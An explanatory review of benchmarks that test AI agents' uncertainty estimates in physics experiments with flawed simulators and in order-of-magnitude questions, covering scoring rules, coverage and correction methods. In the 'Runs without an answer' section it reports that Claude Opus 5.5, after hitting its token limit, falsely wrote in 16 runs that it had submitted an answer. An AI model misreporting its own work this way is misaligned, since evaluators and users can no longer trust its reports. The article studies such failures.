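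Novák and colleagues tested eleven models. Each model attempted every task nine times, three times with each of three prompts that gave different amounts of guidance. Averaged over the tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 60% of the expert's score, with an uncertainty of 8 points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 38% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 31%. No open-weight model exceeded 10%. Each company's models ran in a different agent program, so the ranking is of combinations of model and program.

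No session matched the expert on the first three tasks. On JetCalib, six sessions beat the expert, all of them using Gemini 4 Argon. Results were no better with the prompt that included a detailed expert plan than with the one that gave only some physics background.

Scores varied widely between repeated sessions. Three sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 on the Higgs mass task, with the same prompt and settings, scored between 8% and 89%.

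### Mostly overconfident

The agents' error bars were too small far more often than too large. Many sessions stated uncertainties as small as the expert's, or smaller, but their errors were too large for those uncertainties. On JetCalib, many agents stated smaller uncertainties than the expert, but on average their larger pulls hurt their scores more than the narrower error bars helped.

Agents that scored poorly on the Higgs mass task often delivered a statistical model that did not fit the data. An evaluator can detect a poor fit without knowing the true value, so this check would also work on real measurements. Most of the programs that returned no result in any world came from open-weight models.

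In the six JetCalib sessions that beat the expert, the agents' corrections to the jets' energy were about as close to the truth as the expert's, but their uncertainties were about half as large. Most of the expert's uncertainty comes from modelling choices, and it is larger than the differences that the sealed worlds contain, so the agents' narrower error bars were better in these worlds. The expert's extra allowance could be justified in real data, where the simulation itself may be wrong. A simulated test can only show that an error bar covers the effects its designers put into the simulation. Novák and colleagues suggest adding worlds from other simulation programs to test for this.

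### The penalty for a single far miss

The pull term has no upper limit and grows with the square of the error. If an agent matches the expert in 39 worlds and has a pull of 10 in the last, that one world adds about 1.27 to the average penalty and cuts the score to 8%. With a pull of 5 instead, the score would be 54%. In Bailey's survey, about one in forty differences between particle physics measurements was that large.

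*Proper Scoring Rules*, a guide to scoring forecasts in energy markets, explains that the logarithmic score's penalty can become arbitrarily large when a forecast gives almost no probability to what happens. This helps detect overconfidence but can make the score less robust in practice. Real World Data Science's *Choosing the right forecast* (2023) reports a proof by the statisticians Bolin and Wallin that in many cases the logarithmic score is not robust to outliers.

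Gneiting and Raftery show how much this can matter, using 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure, each with a spread calculated from five computer runs. They widened all the spreads by a common factor. The logarithmic score was best at a factor of 2.41. The continuous ranked probability score, a proper score that penalises far misses in proportion to their distance instead of its square, was best at 1.62. The typical error was 1.55 times the typical spread. As derived above, the best common factor for the logarithmic score is the square root of the mean squared z, so the mean squared z of the original forecasts was about 5.8. A minority of forecasts with very small spreads probably contributed much of that value.

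Capping the pull term would limit the damage but make the score easy to exploit. With a cap of 4, an agent could state an uncertainty a thousand times smaller than the expert's, get a precision term of −6.9, and beat the expert in every world, however wrong its answers were.

Novák and colleagues cap some of the penalties but not the pull term. They limit the effect of a far miss by scoring each quantity separately and then averaging, so an agent that gets the Higgs mass badly wrong can still earn credit for the signal strength. Within one quantity, however, a single world can outweigh all the others. To check for this, an evaluator can recalculate the score without the worst world and report both values.

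## SciResearch-Eval: a heating experiment with a flawed simulator

HEP-Ex-Bench gives its agents a detector simulation with the right physics but slightly wrong settings. Scientists often have a worse problem because their model leaves out something that affects the measurement. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), a benchmark from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tests whether agents notice the omission and allow for it. An agent heats a sample, fits a simulator to the temperatures and reports three properties of the material, each with a 95% interval.

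### The experiment

The sample is a flat plate of known thickness. A heater warms its front face, its rear face loses heat to the air, and thermometers record the temperature. The agent has to estimate:

- the conductivity k, which is how easily heat flows through the material
- the heat capacity ρc, which is how much heat a given volume of the material stores
- the heat-transfer coefficient h, which is how fast the rear face loses heat to the air.

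The agent starts with data from one heating experiment and can design up to four more, choosing the heater's power, the duration and the positions of the thermometers. It can also run the simulator and fit it to the data, within a computing budget. It then submits its three estimates with intervals, a prediction for an experiment that is too long and too powerful for it to run, and its written conclusions.

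The "real" sample is itself a simulation, with a finer grid than the agent's simulator and extra physics in some tasks, so Weston and colleagues know the true values exactly. They add random noise to the thermometer readings.

In the tasks with missing physics, the real sample has one of four features that the agent's simulator lacks. Its conductivity may change with temperature, it may contain a glued joint, its front face may radiate heat, or heat may escape through its sides.

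A simplified calculation shows how a glued joint misleads the fit. When heat flows steadily, a plate of thickness L resists it by L/k, and the joint adds a resistance R. The simulator assumes a plate in one piece, so it can only match the total resistance by using the wrong conductivity:

L/k_fit = L/k + R

If the joint adds 14% to the resistance, the fitted conductivity is 12% too low. Weston and colleagues show a practice task with an error of this size, in which the best fit looked nearly perfect. The only clue was a pattern in the remaining misfit, which reached about 25 times the thermometer noise.

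The fitting tool also returns an uncertainty, but it calculates this as if the simulator were correct. More data would shrink the uncertainty but leave the 12% error unchanged. Weston and colleagues point out that the statisticians Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and Anthony O'Hagan showed in 2014 that fitting an imperfect model without accounting for its error gives wrong estimates of physical parameters, with uncertainties that are too small.

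### How the interval score works

The benchmark scores each interval with the interval score. Let l and u be the lower and upper ends of the interval and y the true value, all as base-10 logarithms. Then

IS = (u − l) + 40 × (the distance by which the interval misses y)

The distance is 0 if the interval contains y, and lower scores are better. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) describes the width as a measure of sharpness and the rest of the score as a penalty for a forecast that was too high or too low. The factor of 40 is 2/0.05, where 0.05 is the probability left outside a 95% interval. For a 90% interval, the factor would be 20.

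The score is proper because of this factor. Suppose the agent moves the upper end u outwards by a small step. The interval becomes wider by that step, which always costs the agent the same amount. But if the true value lies above u, the miss shrinks by the step and the penalty falls by 40 times as much. The expected score therefore changes with u at the rate

1 − 40 × P(y > u)

where P(y > u) is the probability that the true value lies above u. The rate is negative, so widening pays, as long as this probability is more than 1/40, or 2.5%. Below 2.5%, widening costs more than it saves. The same argument applies to the lower end. The best interval therefore runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of what the agent believes.

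This is the central 95% interval. An agent that put the whole 5% on one side would also have a valid 95% interval, but its expected score would be worse. The score uses only these two percentiles of the stated distribution, whereas the logarithmic score uses the distribution's density at the true value.

Weston and colleagues use logarithms because the samples range from polymers to stainless steel, with conductivities between 0.3 and 15 watts per metre per kelvin. An error of 0.2 would be large for a polymer but negligible for steel. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) explain that a proper score stays proper if the evaluator takes the logarithm of both the forecast and the true value before scoring, and that the score then measures relative errors.

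### Four intervals for a true value of 0.70

Weston and colleagues give four example intervals for a sample with a conductivity of 0.70. The table splits each score into its two parts.

| Interval | Width | 40 × miss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68–0.72 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0.35–1.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.80–1.75 | 0.34 | 2.32 | 2.66 |
| 1.15–1.25 | 0.04 | 8.62 | 8.66 |

For the third interval, the width is log₁₀(1.75/0.80) = 0.34 and the miss is log₁₀(0.80/0.70) = 0.058. Multiplying the miss by the factor of 40 gives 2.32. If the agent had extended the lower end to 0.70, its score would have been 0.40.

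The penalty grows in proportion to the miss, while the penalty in the logarithmic score for a normal distribution grows with the square of the miss. Even an agent that states no uncertainty therefore gets a finite score. If errors are normal, an interval of zero width has an expected score 6.8 times that of an interval of the right width. The ratio is 1.9 for an interval half the right width and 1.7 for one twice the right width. According to the prompt given to agents, the benchmark "heavily" penalises narrow intervals that miss and "mildly" penalises needlessly wide ones, but the difference is small when the width is off by a factor of two.

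### Tasks, controls and models

The main test has 93 tasks. Weston and colleagues generated them after they finished developing the benchmark, and froze them before any model saw them. They ran nine models three times on each task, for 2,511 runs in total.

In 38 of the tasks, the simulator omits real physics and the agent has no correct alternative. Other tasks pose different problems, such as data that cannot determine all three properties, a simulator with too coarse a grid, or several simulators of which only one is correct. About 30% of all tasks are controls in which nothing is wrong. They identify models that treat every simulator as flawed, because those models' intervals would be needlessly wide on the controls.

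Weston and colleagues also checked the tasks with scripted strategies before testing any AI models. On the original practice tasks, a script that knew the true model averaged an interval score of 0.009, a careful script averaged 0.018, and a naive script that trusted every fit averaged 1.54. A careful agent could therefore do well without knowing the true model.

Eight of the nine models ran in October. Anthropic released the ninth, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Weston and colleagues added it with the same tasks, prompt and limits, and wrote down their plan for the comparison before running it.

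### Narrow intervals around wrong values

Most models handled everything except missing physics. The table shows coverage for four of them at their default settings, counting runs that never submitted an answer as misses.

| Situation | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong (controls) | 99% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Data cannot determine every property | 97% | 98% | 100% | 88% |
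| Grid too coarse | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Right simulator on a menu | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Missing physics | 84% | 98% | 58% | 40% |
| Missing physics, prompt stresses true properties | 97% | 100% | 66% | 39% |
| Missing physics and coarse grid | 99% | 100% | 72% | 41% |
| Menu without a right simulator (3 tasks) | 96% | 93% | 30% | 19% |

The prompt in the sixth row asks for the sample's actual physical properties, with intervals that reflect any inadequacy of the simulator. Opus did slightly better with this prompt but still missed a third of the values, so misunderstanding the question can't explain most of its failures.

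Opus's coverage over all 93 tasks is about 84%, but this figure doesn't show that nearly all of its misses came from the tasks with missing physics. The next table therefore covers only those 38 tasks. It reports the median error and the median half-width, where the half-width is the distance from the estimate to the end of the interval.

| Model | Coverage | Interval score | Error | Half-width |
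|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 0.020 | 0.2% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 0.037 | 0.2% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 0.75 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 0.77 | 17% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 1.35 | 19% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 1.39 | 17% | 3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | 1.43 | 18% | 3% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 1.76 | 17% | 1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 2.07 | 20% | 1% |

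Astra and Fable were calibrated because their estimates were more accurate, not because they stated more uncertainty. Their errors were 70 to 100 times smaller than the other models', and their intervals were narrower than those of the other current Claude models.

Better error bars alone would have left most of the gap between Opus and Astra. If Opus's errors are roughly normal on the log10 scale, a median error of 17% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.10. The best interval at that accuracy would run from about 0.6 to 1.6 times the estimate. Its expected score would be about 0.5, which is better than the 0.77 Opus got but still about 13 times Astra's score.

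The weakest models might have done better without running any experiments. An agent that gave the benchmark's whole range of conductivities, 0.3 to 15, as its interval would score 1.70 on conductivity. Muse Glimmer and Gemma averaged worse than that over the three properties. Weston and colleagues say that scores above 1 mean "confidently wrong", but an interval whose ends differ by more than a factor of ten also scores above 1, even if it contains the true value.

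The models that got the properties wrong still made good predictions. In every run with missing physics, the temperature in the hidden experiment fell within the range predicted by the current Claude models and Astra. A fit can compensate for a missing effect by distorting the conductivity, and the simulator may then predict temperatures well. An evaluator who scored only predictions would have passed Opus, although its conductivities were wrong.

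### How Astra and Fable got the right values

In one practice task, the sample's conductivity rises with temperature, but the simulator treats it as constant. The task was to estimate the conductivity at room temperature, which is 0.70. Opus heated the sample strongly in every experiment, so each fit gave the conductivity of a hot sample. It reported 1.2 with an interval of 0.80 to 1.75 (the third example interval above). Astra also ran experiments with gentle heating and reported 0.70 with an interval of 0.68 to 0.72. Opus could have found the answer in its own data, because extrapolating its two fits to zero heating gives 0.71.

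Astra generally looked for conditions in which the flawed simulator is accurate. Gentle heating removes effects that depend on temperature, short experiments end before much heat has escaped through the sides, and thermometers inside the plate can locate a joint. Astra ran an experiment with at most half the initial power in 70% of the runs with missing physics, compared with 8% for Opus. In 96% of runs, Astra based its final estimates on a single data set, which the simulator typically fitted to within 1.4 times the noise. Opus usually pooled data that the simulator could not fit, with a typical misfit of 21 times the noise. Opus also ran only about two of its four allowed experiments, while Astra always ran all four.

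Recognising the missing effect helped calibration but did not ensure it. Weston and colleagues had Opus 5.5 and Astra, two of the models tested, judge whether each agent's written conclusions named the effect that explained the misfit. Opus named it in 35% of runs, Astra in 66% and Fable in 89%. But when Opus named the effect, its intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time, compared with 82% for Astra when Astra did not name it. The judges agreed on 98% of the conclusions and did not know which model had written each one, but nobody checked their verdicts against human ones. The benchmark's scores do not depend on these verdicts.

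### Why coverage could not rank the best models

Fable's coverage was 99% and Astra's was 94%. A calibrated model would have 95% coverage, so Fable's higher figure is not better. Each figure comes from 342 intervals (38 tasks, three runs and three properties). If the intervals were independent, a calibrated model's coverage would usually be between about 93% and 97%. Fable's intervals were probably slightly too wide for its errors, and Astra's coverage looks almost perfect.

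The interval score nevertheless favours Fable by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 2.7. Fable's advantage is concentrated in the samples that lose heat through their sides, where its coverage was 97% and Astra's was 85%. On samples with a joint or a temperature-dependent conductivity, Astra's coverage was 99% or 100%. Astra's overall coverage of 94% therefore combines intervals that are too wide for some effects and too narrow for another. The median figures fit this pattern, since Astra's half-width was more than ten times its error, compared with about three times for a calibrated model with normal errors.

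Coverage is also a poor guide among the models that failed. Their typical errors were all between 17% and 20%, so the differences in coverage mostly reflect how wide their intervals were. Opus had the widest intervals and the highest coverage, and Muse Glimmer and Gemma had the narrowest intervals and the lowest coverage.

The published ranking also has a weakness, because Weston and colleagues rank models by the geometric mean of their interval scores. This is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the scores. Bosse and colleagues warn that taking the logarithm after scoring, instead of before, makes a proper score improper. In their simulated example, overconfident models ranked best. Bracher and colleagues recommend summing the scores or taking their ordinary average, which keeps the score proper.

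To see the problem, suppose a cautious agent scores 0.10 on each of 20 tasks, while a bolder agent scores 0.02 on 17 of them and misses badly on the other three, scoring 1.0 on each. The cautious agent has the better average, 0.10 against 0.17, but the bolder agent has the better geometric mean, 0.036 against 0.10.

This is unlikely to have changed the benchmark's main result, because the geometric mean favours overconfident models and they still scored at least 20 times worse than Astra. It could matter more for close comparisons between overconfident models, such as the near tie between Sonnet 5.5 and Opus.

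### Hints

Weston and colleagues tested whether a paragraph of advice in the prompt would help the three Claude 5.5 models. They used the 66 tasks in which these models had room to improve, including all 38 with missing physics, and tried three hints separately:

- The practice hint listed general scientific advice, such as checking that the misfit looks random and that the grid is fine enough.
- The calibration hint said that the fitting tool's ranges assume a correct simulator, and told the agent to estimate the possible bias and widen its intervals if the evidence showed otherwise.
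- The strategy hint described what Astra does, which is to find conditions in which the simulator is accurate, confirm the fit and base the estimates on those data.

The practice hint produced a small gain for Opus and no detectable gain for the other two models. The calibration hint changed coverage by at most one percentage point for each model and had no detectable effect on the interval scores.

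The calibration hint was partly redundant, which may explain some of this. The prompt already told the agents that the benchmark scored their intervals for calibration, and in the newer tasks it asked them to allow for an inadequate simulator. The hint also did not give the size of the bias, so the agents still had to estimate it, which is the hard part. A scripted strategy that estimated the simulator's error by comparing fits to early and late data had only 47% coverage on practice tasks with missing physics and a coarse grid. Both fits use the same flawed simulator, so they can agree even when both are wrong.

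The strategy hint worked better. The interval score improved by a factor of 2.5 for Opus, 1.6 for Sonnet and 1.8 for Haiku. Their estimates moved closer to the true values, and the typical error fell by a factor of 2.5 for Opus and Sonnet. Coverage barely reflects this progress, rising by only 4 points for Opus, 0 for Sonnet and 7 for Haiku, because the intervals narrowed along with the errors.

The effect of this hint depended on which physics the simulator was missing. For temperature-dependent conductivity, Opus's coverage rose from 73% to 98%, because the agent only needs to heat the sample gently. For heat loss through the sides, coverage stayed at about a third. For radiation, Opus's typical error fell from about 11% to 4%, but its coverage dropped from 70% to 63%.

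Weston and colleagues wrote the strategy hint after studying Astra's runs on the test tasks, so it could have been fitted to those tasks. They therefore generated a new set, with 34 missing-physics tasks, and committed to a single measure of success before creating the set. The gains were similar, at 2.2 times for Opus and 1.7 times for Sonnet and Haiku, and coverage again barely changed. Opus ran a gentle experiment in 93% of runs with the hint and 6% without it, so it could follow the strategy but rarely used it unprompted.

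### More reasoning

The main test used each provider's default setting for how much a model reasons before it acts. After a small pilot on practice tasks, Weston and colleagues registered two predictions about Opus at its maximum setting. They expected its interval score on missing-physics tasks to improve and to be no worse than Astra's at its default setting.

The table shows results for the 38 missing-physics tasks. Token counts are medians per run, where tokens are the pieces of text a model writes.

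| Model and setting | Interval score, compared with default | Coverage | Tokens written | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, default | – | 62% | 3,500 | $0.14 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 2.9 times better | 76% | 5,100 | $0.28 |
| Opus 5.5, extra high | 28 times better | 97% | 47,200 | $1.54 |
| Opus 5.5, maximum | 23 times better | 93% | 75,700 | $2.96 |
| Sonnet 5.5, maximum | 7.7 times better | 89% | 86,100 | $1.61 |
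| Haiku 5.5, maximum | 11 times better | 90% | 95,800 | $0.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | – | 94% | 3,300 | $1.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 2.1 times better | 100% | 19,200 | $3.10 |
| Fable 5.2, low | 12 times worse | 80% | 2,800 | $0.24 |
| Fable 5.2, default | – | 99% | 20,800 | $1.56 |

Both predictions held. The gain for Opus at maximum was 23-fold (confidence interval 16 to 33). The test detected no difference between Opus at maximum and Astra at its default, although Weston and colleagues note that Astra could be up to about 1.3 times better. Scores on the control tasks also improved, so Opus had not simply widened all its intervals.

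Opus got there by picking the most trustworthy of its existing data and stating a realistic uncertainty, whereas Astra designed experiments that the simulator could explain. At maximum effort, Opus named the missing effect in 93% of runs and based its estimates on a single data set in 99%. But it ran a gentle experiment in only 18%, and the data it chose still disagreed with the simulator by about five times the noise.

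Longer reasoning did not help every model. Qwen3.8 wrote about 70,000 tokens per run at its default setting, almost as many as Opus at maximum, but its coverage was 38%. Sonnet 4.5, Muse Glimmer and Gemma showed no detectable gain at their highest settings, although Sonnet 4.5 and Muse Glimmer barely reasoned any longer there. Fable got worse with less reasoning. At its low setting, it wrote about as much as Astra did by default, but its interval score was 6.5 times worse than Astra's.

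A comparison at default settings therefore partly measures how much reasoning each company chose as its default. An evaluator who tested only the default would have concluded that Opus 5.5 can't handle a flawed simulator.

### Runs without an answer

At maximum effort, Opus failed to submit an answer in 33 of its 198 runs, seven of them on missing-physics tasks. Every agent had a limit of 600,000 input tokens per run, and long reasoning used this up because the system resends the whole conversation to the model at each turn. An agent that reached the limit got one last turn in which it could only submit. In these 33 runs, Opus did not submit on that turn either, and in 16 of them it wrote that it had.

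The result depends on how runs without an answer are scored. Opus's coverage at its maximum setting was 99% on the answers it submitted, but 93% with missing answers counted as misses. The interval score can't simply count a missing answer as a miss, because it depends on the interval's width and the distance by which it misses, and a missing answer has neither. When Weston and colleagues gave each missing run the score of Opus's worst task at its default setting, the 23-fold gain fell to 17-fold. HEP-Ex-Bench scores a missing result as a very wide answer. An evaluator could do the same here with a fixed interval that spans all plausible values.

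Weston and colleagues also reran the 33 runs with twice the input budget. Opus then submitted in 22 of them, and its coverage rose to 99%. Its coverage was therefore lower at maximum than at extra high mostly because of the budget they had chosen, though the model itself was responsible for its false statements about having submitted.

Fable at its maximum setting hit the same limit in 60 of 66 runs. It submitted in the last turn each time, but its interval score was 1.4 times worse than at its default setting. This is weak evidence about whether more reasoning would help Fable, because the limit cut most of the runs short.

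### One kind of experiment on simulated samples

All the tasks are about heat flowing through a plate. Weston and colleagues chose a single well-understood problem so that they could control each flaw and check their simulators against exact solutions. They argue that recognising a wrong model is a general skill, but they have not yet tested this claim in another field. An AI model that has learned the standard pitfalls of thermal measurement has an advantage here that it might not have with an unfamiliar instrument.

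The samples are also simulated, which limits this test as it does HEP-Ex-Bench. Coverage of 99% on four effects the designers programmed does not show that Fable's intervals would cover an unknown effect.

The limit of four extra experiments may also have affected the comparison. Astra always used all four and Fable nearly always did, while most other models stopped early. A higher limit might have widened the gap, but Weston and colleagues did not test one.

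The task also has no human baseline. Weston and colleagues released a version that people can play, but have not collected results from it. They caution that a comparison would need care, because people would see plots while the agents see summaries of the data. It is unclear whether a typical laboratory scientist would do better than 62% coverage with the same simulator and four experiments.

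## FermiEval and OpenEstimate: numerical estimates from memory

The agents in the heating experiment could collect more data when unsure. But a language model asked for a number it can't measure, such as the average salary in a profession, has to rely on what it learned in training. Two benchmarks from October 2025 test the error bars on such estimates. In FermiEval, models give intervals, which were far too narrow. In OpenEstimate, they give full probability distributions, which were too narrow for some subjects and too wide for another.

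### Order-of-magnitude questions

A Fermi question asks for a rough estimate of something that few people would know exactly. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 Fermi questions from Science Olympiad, a school competition, and used half to fit corrections and half for testing. One question asks for the force on a tennis ball served at 120 miles per hour. The reference value is always a power of ten, in this case 10³ newtons, and FermiEval stores only the exponent, 3.

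The prompt asked for a confidence interval from 10^L to 10^U, where L and U are whole numbers. The model could reason briefly first, but its whole response had to stay under 256 tokens. Epstein and colleagues asked for intervals at the 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8% levels.

The paper tested six models, all weak by 2026 standards. Three were small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model (Grok-3-mini in the text, but Grok 4 Fast in the results table). The other three were open-weight models, the largest of which was Qwen2.5-32B.

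The benchmark uses the same interval score as the heating experiment, calculated on the exponents. At the 99% level, the probability α left outside the interval is 0.01, and the penalty for a miss is 200 times the distance between the answer and the interval. If a model gives 10¹² to 10¹⁴ as a 99% interval and the answer is 10¹⁵, the width adds 2 and the miss adds 200, for a score of 202.

### Intervals that did not widen with the stated level

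On average, the 99% intervals contained the reference value only about 65% of the time. Coverage stayed about the same whichever confidence level the prompt requested. For GPT-4o-mini, it was 63% at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. If a model's beliefs followed a normal distribution, its 99% interval would be 1.57 times as wide as its 90% interval.

GPT-4o-mini's misses were large. Its average score was 27.9 at the 90% level and 237.6 at the 99% level. If it gave roughly the same intervals at both levels, as its similar coverage suggests, these scores imply that the intervals were about 4.6 powers of ten wide on average. On the questions it missed, the reference value was about three powers of ten outside the interval on average. A few questions with extreme answers may account for much of that distance, since the benchmark includes exponents from −100 to 100.

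Some of the misses may come from errors in the benchmark. One question asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and the reference value is 10¹³. But the state's area is about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny is 1.9 centimetres wide, so a square grid would need about 3 × 10¹⁴ pennies. A model that answered 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ would be right, but at the 99% level the benchmark would penalise it by 200 points. This question is one of only four examples in the paper, too few to estimate how common such errors are.

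### Conformal adjustment

Conformal adjustment corrects intervals by checking how badly a model's earlier intervals missed. It does not need access to the model's internals or an assumption about the shape of its errors. Epstein and colleagues applied it as follows:

1. Collect the model's intervals for n questions with known answers, called the calibration set.
2. For each question, calculate s = max(L − y, y − U), where y is the answer. This is the distance by which the interval missed, or a negative number if the answer was inside.
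3. Sort the s values from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For every new question, subtract q from L and add q to U.

Suppose a model has given 80% intervals for nine questions. In one of them, the interval was 10⁴ to 10⁶ and the answer was 10⁹, so s = max(4 − 9, 9 − 6) = 3. The nine sorted values are

−2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 6

Five of the nine intervals contained the answer (a value of 0 means the answer was exactly at one end), so coverage was 56%. The position is k = 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth value is 3. The evaluator therefore moves both ends of every new interval outwards by three powers of ten, so an interval of 10⁵ to 10⁷ becomes 10² to 10¹⁰.

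This works because the s of a tenth question of the same kind is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so the chance that it is no larger than the eighth smallest of the nine known values is at least 80%. The guarantee fails if the new questions are harder than the calibration questions. It also applies only to the average over all questions, so coverage can be too high for easy questions and too low for hard ones.

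On the test questions, conformal adjustment brought the coverage of 99% intervals to about 99%. Epstein and colleagues report that it reduced the interval score by 54%, which matches the result for GPT-4o-mini at the 99% level, where the score fell from 238 to 109. The average reduction over the three commercial models was 59% at the 99% level, 28% at 95% and 25% at 90%.

But the adjusted intervals are not very informative. With about 1% of answers still outside, a score of 109 means that the intervals were tens of orders of magnitude wide, the remaining misses were that large, or some of both. If the calibration set contained all 500 fitting questions, q at the 99% level was the fifth-largest miss, so a few extreme questions or wrong reference values could have determined the correction for every interval.

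The correction also widens every interval by the same number of powers of ten, even though the model probably knows more about tennis serves than about the total weight of the world's ants.

Coverage after the adjustment provides little information about the model, because the method would give even randomly chosen intervals about 99% coverage. Evaluators should therefore also report the original coverage and the size of q. The interval score remains informative after the adjustment, since a model with better original intervals needs less widening.

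### Reading uncertainty from token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it has to answer with a single whole number, these probabilities show how likely the model is to give each answer. Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for the exponent alone and read the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens. They scaled these to add up to 1, then added exponents, starting with the most likely, until the total passed the requested confidence level. The interval runs from the smallest to the largest of the exponents added. The other two companies' interfaces did not expose enough probabilities for this method.

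Epstein and colleagues also adjusted the probabilities with a temperature T, raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them so they sum to 1. If the model gives the exponents 5, 6 and 7 probabilities of 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04, a 95% interval needs only 5 and 6. With T = 2, the probabilities become 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13, and the interval has to include 7 as well. They chose the temperature with the best interval score on the fitting questions.

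The table compares the methods for GPT-4o-mini.

| Stated level | Coverage, written interval | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, written interval | Score, token probabilities | Score, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

Token probabilities gave much better coverage than the written intervals, but still fell well short of 99%. At the 90% level, their interval score was worse because the extra width added more to the score than the better coverage removed, possibly because a single unlikely exponent far from the others stretches the whole interval. Reading only the first token could also miss answers that need more than one, such as negative exponents if the minus sign is a separate token.

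Epstein and colleagues recommend this method when no questions with known answers are available. However, without such questions an evaluator cannot fit the temperature.

### The perception-tunnel account

Epstein and colleagues also suggest that the overconfidence arises because a model has a reasonable distribution of possible answers but uses only a slice of it each time it answers. The slice contains a fixed share β of the total probability, and its position varies at random. The model then gives the correct interval for the slice instead of for the whole distribution.

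An interval at level 1 − α contains that share of the slice, so its share of the whole distribution is

coverage = β(1 − α)

If the whole distribution is calibrated, coverage can never exceed β, which would explain why coverage stops rising as the requested confidence level increases.

The account also suggests a correction, which the paper calls quantile adjustment. The evaluator asks the same question many times and takes the α/2 quantile of the lower ends and the 1 − α/2 quantile of the upper ends. Suppose β is 0.6 and the prompt asks for 90% intervals. The slice starts anywhere between the 0th and 40th percentiles of the whole distribution. The model's lower end is 3 percentile points above the start, so it falls between the 3rd and 43rd percentiles. Its 5% quantile is 3 + 0.05 × 40 = 5, which is the 5th percentile of the whole distribution. Each interval covers only 54%, but the combined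 interval covers 90%. Epstein and colleagues prove that this works for any β if the account is right, but they report no test of it on real models.

GPT-4o-mini's coverage fits the formula moderately well. With β = 0.65, the predicted coverage is 59% at the 90% level, 62% at 95% and 64% at 99%, compared with actual values of 63%, 59% and 64%. With 500 questions, each actual value is uncertain by about 2 percentage points. But a simpler explanation, that the model writes the same kind of interval whatever level the prompt requests, fits equally well and predicts coverage of about 62% at every level. Requesting 50% intervals would distinguish the two, because the tunnel account predicts coverage of about 33% and the simpler explanation still predicts 62%. Epstein and colleagues tested no levels below 90%.

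Asking the model the same question repeatedly would also test the tunnel account. With β = 0.65, the lower end of a 99% interval should vary between the lowest percentiles and the 35th percentile of the model's distribution. If the model gives nearly the same interval every time, the tunnel account is wrong and quantile adjustment cannot help.

GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities give the account some support, since they were spread more widely than its written intervals. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) reports similar evidence. A probe, which is a small model trained to read a language model's internal activations, could predict how much the language model's numerical answers would vary. A model can therefore contain information about uncertainty that doesn't appear in any single answer.

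An appendix to the FermiEval paper proposes that models are overconfident because they write out one line of reasoning and then state only the uncertainty that remains if this reasoning is right. A model that assumes the wrong weight for an ant, for example, will centre its interval on the wrong total. Averaging over many lines of reasoning would restore the missing uncertainty. Epstein and colleagues did not measure this effect, and later evidence suggests that it is at most part of the cause. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) compared nine reasoning models with two that do not reason before answering, and found the two about as overconfident as the others.

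Models may also trust a claim more because they made it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated their confidence in each of the four options of multiple-choice questions. The four ratings should add up to 100%, but they totaled between 198% and 315% when the prompt presented the answers as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when it presented them as the user's. Nobody seems to have tried this with intervals. An evaluator could present a model's interval as someone else's and ask the model how likely the interval is to contain the answer.

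### OpenEstimate's statistics and distributions

Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OPENESTIMATE*, wanted questions whose answers are known but unlikely to appear in any training data. They took three data sets and calculated averages for randomly chosen subgroups, such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and whose blood mercury is within a certain range. They kept a subgroup only if its average differed from the overall one by at least 5%. The benchmark has 178 statistics:

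- 43 on jobs and pay from Glassdoor, a jobs website
- 61 on company funding from PitchBook, a financial database
- 74 on health from NHANES, a US government survey.

For 19 of the statistics, the average is over the whole data set. The others combine up to three conditions.

The model states a prior, a probability distribution that describes its beliefs before it sees any data. It chooses a normal, log-normal or beta distribution and gives the parameters. A log-normal distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and a beta distribution covers proportions between 0 and 1. The prompt tells the model to describe its uncertainty about the average, not the variation between individuals. This matters because adults' weights may vary by 20 kg while their average is known to within 1 kg.

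Renda and colleagues tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and two sizes of Meta's Llama. They excluded the smaller Llama from most of the analysis because it got the units wrong.

### The error ratio

The units differ between statistics, so Renda and colleagues compare each model with a simple baseline. They draw five random records from the relevant subgroup, such as five patients, and estimate the average from those alone. The error ratio is

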